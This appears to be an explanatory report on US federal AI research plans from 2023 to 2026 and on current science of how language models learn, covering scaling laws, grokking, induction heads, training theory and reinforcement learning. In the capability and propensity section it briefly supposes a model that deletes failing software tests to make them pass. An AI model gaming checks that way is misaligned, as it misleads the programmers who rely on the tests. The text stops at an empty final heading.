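# Long-term government research into how generative AI models learn and how their risks grow with capability

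## What is this research, and when did governments commit to it?

Generative AI models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that produce new text, images, code or actions after training on large amounts of data. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody can yet fully explain how training gives a model its abilities or predict what the next model will be able to do. Some researchers study how the models learn, while others try to measure how much harm a model could do and whether that grows as models improve. In the United States, a federal plan of May 2023 made this work a long-term research priority, and the next administration took up parts of it in July 2025, for somewhat different reasons.

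### How training produces a model

A generative model is a mathematical function. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Parameters are adjustable numbers that determine what the function computes, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers and journalists also call them weights, as in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), a guide to the dispute over whether companies should publish them.

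Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, changes that. The computer takes a passage from the training data, runs the model to predict each token from the ones before it, and scores the predictions. The score is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, N for the number of tokens in the passage, and p for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token that was given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that was given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, which is roughly the loss at the start of training.

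Then comes the adjustment. For every parameter the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The symbol η is the step size. The computer repeats this process over a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer to each prediction is the next token in the text. Image generators often train on a different task, such as removing noise that the developers have added to a picture, but the computer still scores each prediction and adjusts the model.

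A pretrained language model is good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers address this through post-training, in which they train the model further on example conversations, using the same loss as in pretraining. They also generate many answers to the same request with the model, score them, and adjust its parameters to make the high-scoring answers more probable. The scores can come from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

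A language model picks up its abilities in training, whereas a payroll program can calculate tax because a programmer wrote the lines that do it. The model's developers write code for the function, the loss and the adjustments, and none of that code mentions tax, French or chess. For example, training text contains sums, so a model that completes sums correctly has a slightly lower loss. The parameters might encode a general method of adding or a large store of common sums, and either would lower the loss. Researchers can't tell from the loss which one happened, because it is an average over a vast number of tokens and sums contribute very little to it. To find out, they have to test the model on sums it is unlikely to have seen before.

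Anyone who has a model's parameters can print out every number, but researchers can so far interpret only some of them. Developers therefore find out what they have made largely by testing it, and sometimes by watching it in use. CNN reported in August 2026 that the most sophisticated models from OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to behave in ways their developers had not intended and could not predict.

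A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but one that fails may still be able to do it with a different prompt, different tools or more attempts.

### Capability, propensity, risk

Because of that asymmetry, researchers define a model's capability as what it can do when its user gets the best out of it. Its propensity is what it tends to do. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a failing set of software tests pass. The model may be capable of both repairing the fault and deleting the tests. Which one it tends to do when nobody has forbidden the deletion is a propensity, and an evaluation that only measures whether it can repair faults will miss it.

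Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It depends on a model's capability and propensity, but also on who is using the model and what could prevent the harm. CNN's guide explains that a company that keeps its weights private can monitor misuse of the model, but once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and retrain the model for their own task. The same parameters, with the same test scores, therefore carry different risks in the two settings. A capability score alone doesn't measure risk, although people often treat it as if it did.

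Fundamental research seeks an explanation or a general method rather than a product. For example, it might explain why training produces a general method of addition in one case and memorized sums in another, or find a way to use tests on today's models to predict what an untested one will do. Testing next month's model for one dangerous skill is useful, but it is not fundamental in this sense.

### The plan of May 2023

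The United States set out its commitment in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The council coordinates science policy across executive branch agencies, and the writing team came from more than a dozen of them. The plan followed earlier ones from 2016 and 2019 and reused text from both. The council judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid, reaffirmed eight strategies and added a ninth on international collaboration.

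The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for advice in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It received over 60 replies, most of which touched on ethics or on safety and security. The finished plan mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before the plan came out. So the federal writers probably added the passages on generative AI late, and not in response to public requests.

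Those passages are in Strategy 1, which covers long-term investment in "fundamental and responsible" AI research. The council used "fundamental" broadly, to include everything from foundational work on learning and reasoning to what it called use-inspired research in fields like farming and health care. Most of the strategy's ten lines of effort have little to do with how generative models learn. These include one on robots, one on perception, two on hardware, and one on training a shared model across many devices without pooling their data.

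The most relevant paragraph in Strategy 1 covers the theoretical capabilities and limitations of AI. In it, the council conceded that there was not yet a good understanding of what AI can and cannot do in principle. It called for theoretical work on how some techniques, "especially generative AI", work, and on their "emerging properties", which it did not define there. It said that several disciplines were studying the question, including mathematics, control sciences and computer science, but that the field "lacks unified theoretical models or frameworks to understand AI system performance". It wanted such a theory so that AI could be used safely and responsibly. Elsewhere in the strategy, it added that a better understanding of how deep networks build their internal representations could lead to designs that need less training data and handle uncertainty more directly.

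The research that the council singled out in the paragraph is narrower, though. It concerns computational solvability, meaning which classes of problems AI algorithms can in theory solve on existing hardware. Knowing that a problem is unsolvable, the council argued, would push researchers towards approximate solutions or new kinds of hardware. This is a respectable question, but it is only loosely connected to the one about emerging properties. Although a proof that no algorithm can solve some class of problems would apply to every model ever trained, a proof that some algorithm can solve it wouldn't show whether training on internet text would ever produce that algorithm, which is usually what an official assessing a new model wants to know.

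The council addressed risk elsewhere. Its summary of Strategy 1 included efforts "to measure and manage risks associated with generative AI". The closest match in the body of the strategy is the line on general-purpose systems, where the council described foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of unlabelled data and can then adapt to many fields. It noted that these models tended to make things up and repeat biases from unfiltered internet data. It asked for research to reduce both problems, make the models more reliable and more secure against deliberate attack, explain their outputs and protect privacy. It also wanted safeguards designed into the systems.

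This is much more about managing than measuring. Separate strategies cover benchmarks and standards (the sixth) and safety and security (the fourth). The council did not ask in either of its two passages on generative models whether the risks change as the models get larger or more capable. Someone looking for the origin of that question in federal policy will find little more than a hint in the phrase "emerging properties".

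The plan also provided no funding of its own. It set priorities so that agencies could coordinate their spending. For funding, the council pointed to the president's 2023 budget request, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and the 2023 appropriations act. Only Congress can appropriate federal money, so the commitment of May 2023 amounted only to a set of shared priorities that agencies could cite when requesting funds.

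### A new administration promises a new plan

After the change of president in January 2025, the government set out to replace the 2023 plan. On 29 April it published a call for comments through the coordinating office of NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the government asked how to rewrite the plan to secure the country's position as "the unrivaled world leader in AI". The call closed on 29 May, and NITRD posted 333 replies. The new plan was to cover federal research for the next three to five years, a fairly short period for research that both administrations have called fundamental.

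Before any such plan appeared, the White House issued its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The text is available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Two of the plan's passages address the subject of Strategy 1, and each covers a different part of it.

The passage on advancing the science of AI is about making AI more capable. It describes large language models as a paradigm shift, raises the possibility of others, and recommends investment in "theoretical, computational, and experimental research" so that Americans would be the ones to discover them. It presents theory as a route to the next breakthrough, whereas in 2023 the council wanted theory mainly to understand the limits of existing systems.

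The passage on interpretability, control and robustness addresses how well AI models are understood. Interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside a model that produce its behaviour. Control means keeping a system within bounds whatever its tendencies are, and robustness is reliable behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The passage states that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", which is blunter than the council had been two years earlier. It adds that technologists know in outline how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. That can make behaviour hard to predict, which in turn makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence or other settings where lives are at stake.

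The argument is sensible, but prediction doesn't always require explanation. Doctors could predict aspirin's effect on headaches decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen it work in many patients. Thorough testing might in principle make a model's behavior predictable in the same way. The Action Plan seems to allow for this, since it also calls for work on the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies.

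America's AI Action Plan was also more specific than the council about interpretability. It named the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to lead a development programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for testing AI models. But what counted as a risk had changed. The plan put national security at the centre and instructed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. In 2023 the council had listed harmful bias as one of the two problems it singled out for generative models.

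Both passages leave research priorities to be set in a "forthcoming" National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which OSTP was to lead.

### Has that plan appeared?

As of early October 2026, OSTP had apparently not delivered the AI plan promised in 2025. The most direct evidence is an article on the technology news site The Next Web. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August that OSTP had yet to deliver an AI plan. The article was prompted by a different document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which covers military and homeland technology. The CHIPS and Science Act requires OSTP to produce that strategy after each new National Security Strategy. It lists AI and autonomy among its priorities, but publishing it did not fulfill the 2025 promise.

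The outstanding plan is most likely the R&D strategic plan, though this is an inference. Stan was discussing the absence of open-weight AI (models whose weights anyone can download) from the list of critical technologies, and she expected the outstanding plan to settle open-weight AI's status. The Action Plan's section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI recommends that OSTP publish a new strategic plan.

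Other evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists executive orders and fact sheets but not the strategic plan. However, the newest order listed dates from June 2026, so the site is out of date. In July 2026 the White House also released two documents on general science policy, neither of which is the AI plan. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warned that these documents could disrupt which scientists and projects the government funds.

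The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is a fuller check, auditing all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, with 33 that nobody outside government could verify. Its written findings do not mention the strategic plan. They do say that agencies had done best where issuing a document was enough to satisfy a recommendation, and worst where they needed construction, appropriations or other parties' agreement. This makes the delay look odd, because a strategic plan is a document and OSTP has had the public's comments since the middle of 2025.

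The most recent US plan to set out priorities for this research in any detail dates from May 2023, and the current administration has announced that it intends to rewrite that plan.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

When the new plan comes, it may not have "AI" in its title. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, agencies are to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. They need not revise existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, so the plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 keep their names.

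Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That meaning is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which includes a program that recommends films. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human beings in every domain, but the new term's use in a federal document doesn't imply that such a system exists. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition and to assess whether it should replace the old one.

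Both the old and new terms are currently in use. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, the foundation's page on its work in the field, has the new heading and a notice that the agency is updating its language. It still links to the "National AI Research Institutes", and its link for finding SI funding runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

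## What is known about how generative models learn?

Researchers can predict fairly well how far a given amount of training will lower a language model's loss. They know much less about what the model learns during training. For a few small networks, they have worked out in detail the method the network learned, and several mathematical theories explain parts of the training process. Nobody has a theory that predicts from the training data which abilities the finished model will have.

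### Predicting the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and computing power. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

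$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss per token at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

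The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.937$$

Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term to 0.066 and leaves the third unchanged, so the predicted loss falls to 1.919. This improvement of less than 1% requires twice as much computation, since training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. The geometric average of the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to about 14.7%.

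These figures describe a real model, Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. They had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that the number of training tokens should double whenever the number of parameters doubles. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

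The formula's published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. Rounding in the published exponents caused part of the problem. The rest came from the original fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. One symptom was error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

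| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| The same with parameters doubled | 1.919 | 1.956 |
| The same with tokens doubled | 1.908 | 1.957 |

The original constants implied that extra data would have helped Chinchilla noticeably more than extra parameters, even though the model was supposed to have the ideal balance of the two. They put the ideal ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20. With the corrected constants, doubling the data helps about as much as doubling the parameters, and the ideal ratio is around 20. The correction raised the estimate of the irreducible loss but made the constants consistent with the practical advice, which *Evaluating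 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found to be robust.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice, 20 tokens per parameter, is best only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run. In *Skaling* (2026), a modified version of the Chinchilla formula had about a third of the original's error when extrapolating to larger models on one collection of training runs, although the two did about equally badly on the most distant extrapolations.

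These formulas don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, because a single skill barely affects the average. If one token in a thousand depends on some skill, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by about 0.004. That is less than a quarter of the reduction from doubling Chinchilla's parameters. A skill can therefore go from nearly absent to fairly good while the loss curve stays smooth, which is one reason why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models.

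### Why would loss follow a power law?

There is no agreed explanation for neural scaling laws, the power laws that describe how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. The popular explanation, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that they come from power laws already in the data. Word frequencies, for example, follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. If the things a model has to learn are distributed in the same way, it learns the common ones early, and each further improvement depends on learning something rarer.

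In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made this idea precise enough to test. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model gets more context. From these two statistics, without fitting any parameters, they predicted how loss would fall with more data. The predictions closely matched the results from small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text. They describe their theory as the first to predict this for any modern language model on natural text.

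*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) gives a rival account that does not need a power law in the data. It is based on softmax, the function a language model uses to turn its internal scores into probabilities. When the right answer is a probability close to one, softmax weakens the learning signal as the model approaches it, and in toy models this alone makes the loss fall as a power law with an exponent of 1/3. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are close to 1/3, but that is weak evidence for the account. Comparing datasets would be a better test, because the exponents should differ between datasets if they come from the statistics of language, but not if they come from softmax. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns, however, that the exponents may not be universal and that the form of the law, which both accounts try to explain,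 could partly be an artefact of how researchers fit it.

### Modular addition and "grokking"

Researchers have trained small networks on tasks simple enough to analyze in order to find out what methods the networks learn. The classic example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In a typical experiment, the clock has a prime number of hours, such as 113, and researchers train the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and hold back the rest.

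The network soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the others, so it has memorised its examples. With ordinary statistical models, that would be a good time to stop training. But if training continues, accuracy on the unseen sums can stay low for a very long time and then jump to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits Power and colleagues with first reporting it in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the networks end up with structured "Fourier circuits".

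A Fourier circuit adds by rotating. First, the network represents each number n as an angle, 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs x and y using a school trigonometry identity:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$$

This gives it the angle for x + y, and since angles wrap around after a full turn, the clock arithmetic takes care of itself. Finally, it scores every possible answer z by

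$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(x+y-z)}{113}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when z is the correct answer. With k = 1 the neighbouring answers score 0.998, far too close for comfort. With k = 50 they score about −0.94, but some other wrong answers then come close to 1. The network gets round this by using several values of k at once and adding up the scores, because only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

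Nobody programmed trigonometry into the network, and its training loss was close to zero both when it had memorised the sums and when it could add.

It is less clear why the network switches. Developers usually train with weight decay, which gently pulls every parameter towards zero. Memorising sums requires larger parameters than the general method, so once the network fits its training data, weight decay gradually favours the general method. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* relates the length of the delay before the switch to this difference in size, and describes that length as a question earlier work left open.

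Unlike the models in this setting, language models rarely see the same text many times, so their examples do not divide neatly into memorised and unseen. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) approximated this division by sorting grammar test items according to how much of the relevant material the model had seen in training. In models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, accuracy on the exposed items rose well before accuracy on the others, for five kinds of grammatical rule. This looks like grokking, but the models may well have seen the same rules in other sentences, and even the largest model is tiny by today's standards.

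### Induction heads

The other well-understood mechanism comes from language models themselves. Most of them are transformers, networks made of layers in which components called attention heads look back over the earlier tokens and copy information from some of them. Suppose a story has mentioned "Harriet Vane", and many pages later the word "Harriet" comes up again. A reader expects "Vane". A transformer can do this with two heads in different layers:

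1. A head in an earlier layer copies to each position some information about the token just before it. The position that holds "Vane" now also carries a note that "Harriet" preceded it.
2. At the second "Harriet", a head in a later layer searches for positions whose note matches the current token. It finds "Vane" and raises the probability of "Vane" as the next token.

The second head, the induction head, works even for names and words the model never saw in training, because it only has to match them within the prompt. This makes it a plausible explanation for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters.

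The best evidence about where induction heads come from uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at different points in training. Researchers can run the same test on each copy, note when an ability appears, and look for what changed inside the model at about that time. Olsson and colleagues did this in 2022, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts. At early checkpoints, their models did not benefit from having seen a sequence before. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, in-context learning improved sharply and the loss curve showed a small bump.

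Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it. A one-layer model can't normally form an induction head, because the mechanism takes two steps. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquired, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. This is hard to explain if induction heads are a mere by-product.

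Outside researchers can repeat this kind of work because a few developers publish checkpoints as well as finished models. A widely used example is Pythia, a family of small language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covered, some of them from Pythia. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, on a scale where a random head would score about 0.01.

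Later work also shows that induction heads can do more than copy, and that they are only one of several causes of in-context learning. In the smallest Pythia model, switching off the strongest induction head changed a copying score by 1.41, but switching off the non-attention part of the same layer changed it by 2.16. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proved that the induction circuit can blend predictions from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reported that removing another type of component, the function-vector head, damaged learning from a handful of examples more than removing induction heads did, in all three kinds of model tested.

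Researchers can also trace mechanisms inside a model back to its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that highly repetitive text, mostly from LaTeX and XML documents, makes induction heads form faster, and that in-context learning improves along with them. Results like this one are about as close as researchers have come to identifying which data produces which ability.

Checkpoints show other abilities forming in stages. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) used text from artificial grammars whose rules were all known. The models first learned to predict the last word from the two before it, then learned the rules for larger and larger parts of the sentence, and the loss dropped in a visible step each time. In natural text, thousands of such steps may overlap, which would explain why the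 total loss curve looks smooth.

### Theories of the training process

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the optimistic case for theory but still calls current understanding "primitive". Developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. They can measure every parameter and update, but learning is hard to explain because billions of parameters interact with each other and with data that nobody knows how to describe simply. Each of the main theories deals with this by simplifying part of the problem.

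**Very wide networks as kernel methods.** A kernel method predicts the answer for a new case by combining the answers to known cases, giving more weight to similar ones. The kernel is the formula for similarity. If a network's layers are wide enough, and its starting parameters have the usual scale, each parameter barely has to move during training. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters:

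$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters before training. Two inputs count as similar if adjusting the parameters to change the output for one also changes it for the other:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

For standard regression problems, mathematicians can now solve the entire training process exactly and predict how well the network will do on new cases. The theory explains why networks with far more parameters than examples can still generalise, and why they tend to learn simple functions. However, K is fixed before training starts, so in this theory the network never develops new internal representations of its data. The theory therefore can't account for something like an induction head, and it often overestimates how much data real networks need.

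If the network's output starts out much smaller, the parameters have to move further and the internal representations change, which is called feature learning. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows this by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. With a large output scale, the 200 neurons hardly moved, though the loss still fell. With a small output scale, they grew and clustered along the directions of the three neurons, so the network had found the real structure of the problem. This theory accounts for networks that adapt to their data, though exact solutions are much harder to find. It has helped developers carry over training settings from small models to large ones.

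Methods from statistical physics can predict the average behaviour of a large network from a few summary quantities, just as they can give the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In a standard exercise, one network (the student) learns from examples produced by another (the teacher). The theory can then predict the student's average error for a given amount of data and how its training proceeds. A related simplified model, the deep linear network, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later, in distinct steps. This matches the staged learning seen in models trained on artificial grammars. But these calculations usually assume random inputs without structure, unlike text. Simon and colleagues say that each solvable model captures part of how real networks learn, and that no framework yet unites these models.

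Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. The statistician Sumio Watanabe built **singular learning theory** around this fact. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) defines λ using the volume of nearby parameter space where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε decreases, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. If the data determine all d of a model's parameters, λ is d/2. If 200 of a model's 1,000 parameters can vary freely without affecting the output, λ is 400 instead of 500.

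A lower λ means a simpler solution, and the theory says how much that is worth. In Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data, the favoured solution after n examples is the one with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

where L is the loss on the training data. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the first term is the same for both and the simpler one wins. This gives a natural account of grokking as a competition between memorising and adding. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calculated λ exactly for one family of small networks and found that estimates of it tracked the onset of generalisation during training.

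The theory describes Bayesian learning, but developers instead adjust one set of parameters step by step. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory's connection to that process as conjectural. Estimates of λ may also reveal little beyond how steeply the loss rises around the solution, which researchers could already measure. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory* lists this as one of three obstacles to using the theory on large language models. If these obstacles could be overcome, measuring λ during training might signal when a new mechanism is forming, which would be valuable to regulators and developers.

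### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Scaling laws and most of these theories concern pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from answers scored by a program. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. If it only brings abilities out, evaluators assessing risk could discover what a model might later do by giving the pretrained version (the base model) a great many attempts, but that method will miss some abilities if reinforcement learning creates new ones.

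The usual training procedure gives some reason to suspect a limit. For each problem the model generates a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, those two score 1.73 and the other six score −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every r equals the average and nothing happens. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the model therefore learns nothing directly from the problems it most needs help with. It could still solve them later, if what it learned on easier problems carried over. Most of the dispute is really about how often that happens.

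Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning rarely gives models new reasoning capacity. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k measures how reliably a model solves problems when k = 1, and whether it can solve them at all when k is high. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail at k = 1, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

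With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems than the base models. With more attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in another benchmark. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one properly reasoned solution.

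Studies from 2026 have mostly found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model (the model before this training) solved all 29. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong, since some failures are answers that ran out of space. By that standard, training helped models finish their answers and get them right more reliably, but rarely let them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

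By contrast, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that models acquire new skills by combining old ones. They tested this with artificial operations on strings of text, so that a model couldn't have met the combinations in pretraining. They conclude that a model needs the basic skills first, and that reinforcement learning can then teach it to combine them in ways that carry over to harder problems. Park, Kaur and Arora found something similar with a number puzzle in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). Their models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with new structures, though some structures remained difficult.

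*Composition-RL* (2026) reports the most striking results. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems that chain two questions together reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so Yue and colleagues could fairly reply that a model already solving 40% of such problems had the ability and became more reliable.

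Models don't always succeed at combining skills they have learned. In *OMEGA* (2025), models mastered pairs of mathematical skills separately but, in almost all cases, failed on problems that required both. They also scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways. After reinforcement learning, models taught only one strategy stalled at about 50% to 60% accuracy on harder problems. The model taught both did better because it learned which one to choose.

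The most convincing attempt to reconcile these findings is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025). They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. On those problems, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had reported. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It also raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 steps, where the base model had almost always failed. Training directly on problems far too hard for the model did not bring such gains.

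Pretraining also affected whether reinforcement learning could transfer the skill to problems in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The skill failed to transfer if pretraining had included little or none of the new setting, but transferred well if 1% of the pretraining data came from it.

On this account, both sides were right, but about different problems. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues designed tasks that pretraining couldn't have covered. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus. That may be too strong, because *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still calls the question debated.

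*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests an underlying reason, drawn from the theory of very wide networks. During reinforcement learning, the models stayed in a nearly linear regime around the base model, and their internal representations hardly changed. They improved mainly on easy problems. Learning hard problems extended what they could solve but also made them forget some of the easy ones, and a single overall score can hide both effects.

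Developers can also get past the limit with help from a stronger model. Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, gave it a stronger model's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The new abilities may come more from the stronger model's solutions than from the reinforcement learning, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from such solutions extends what a model can do.

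Testing a new model's base version over many attempts is therefore a useful guide to what ordinary post-training will bring out, but it doesn't give a safe upper limit. None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the amount of training may matter too. When *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* extended a run that seemed to have levelled off by 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%.

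## Why does understanding lag behind capability?

Understanding seems to lag behind capability for two main reasons. Training improves a model's performance without producing an explanation of how the model achieves it, and the mechanisms are hard to read because models store many concepts in the same neurons. Weak mathematical theory, changing training methods, closed models and slow research make the lag worse, but they are probably not the main problem, because developers with full access to their own models can still explain only part of what those models do.

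### Training produces no explanation

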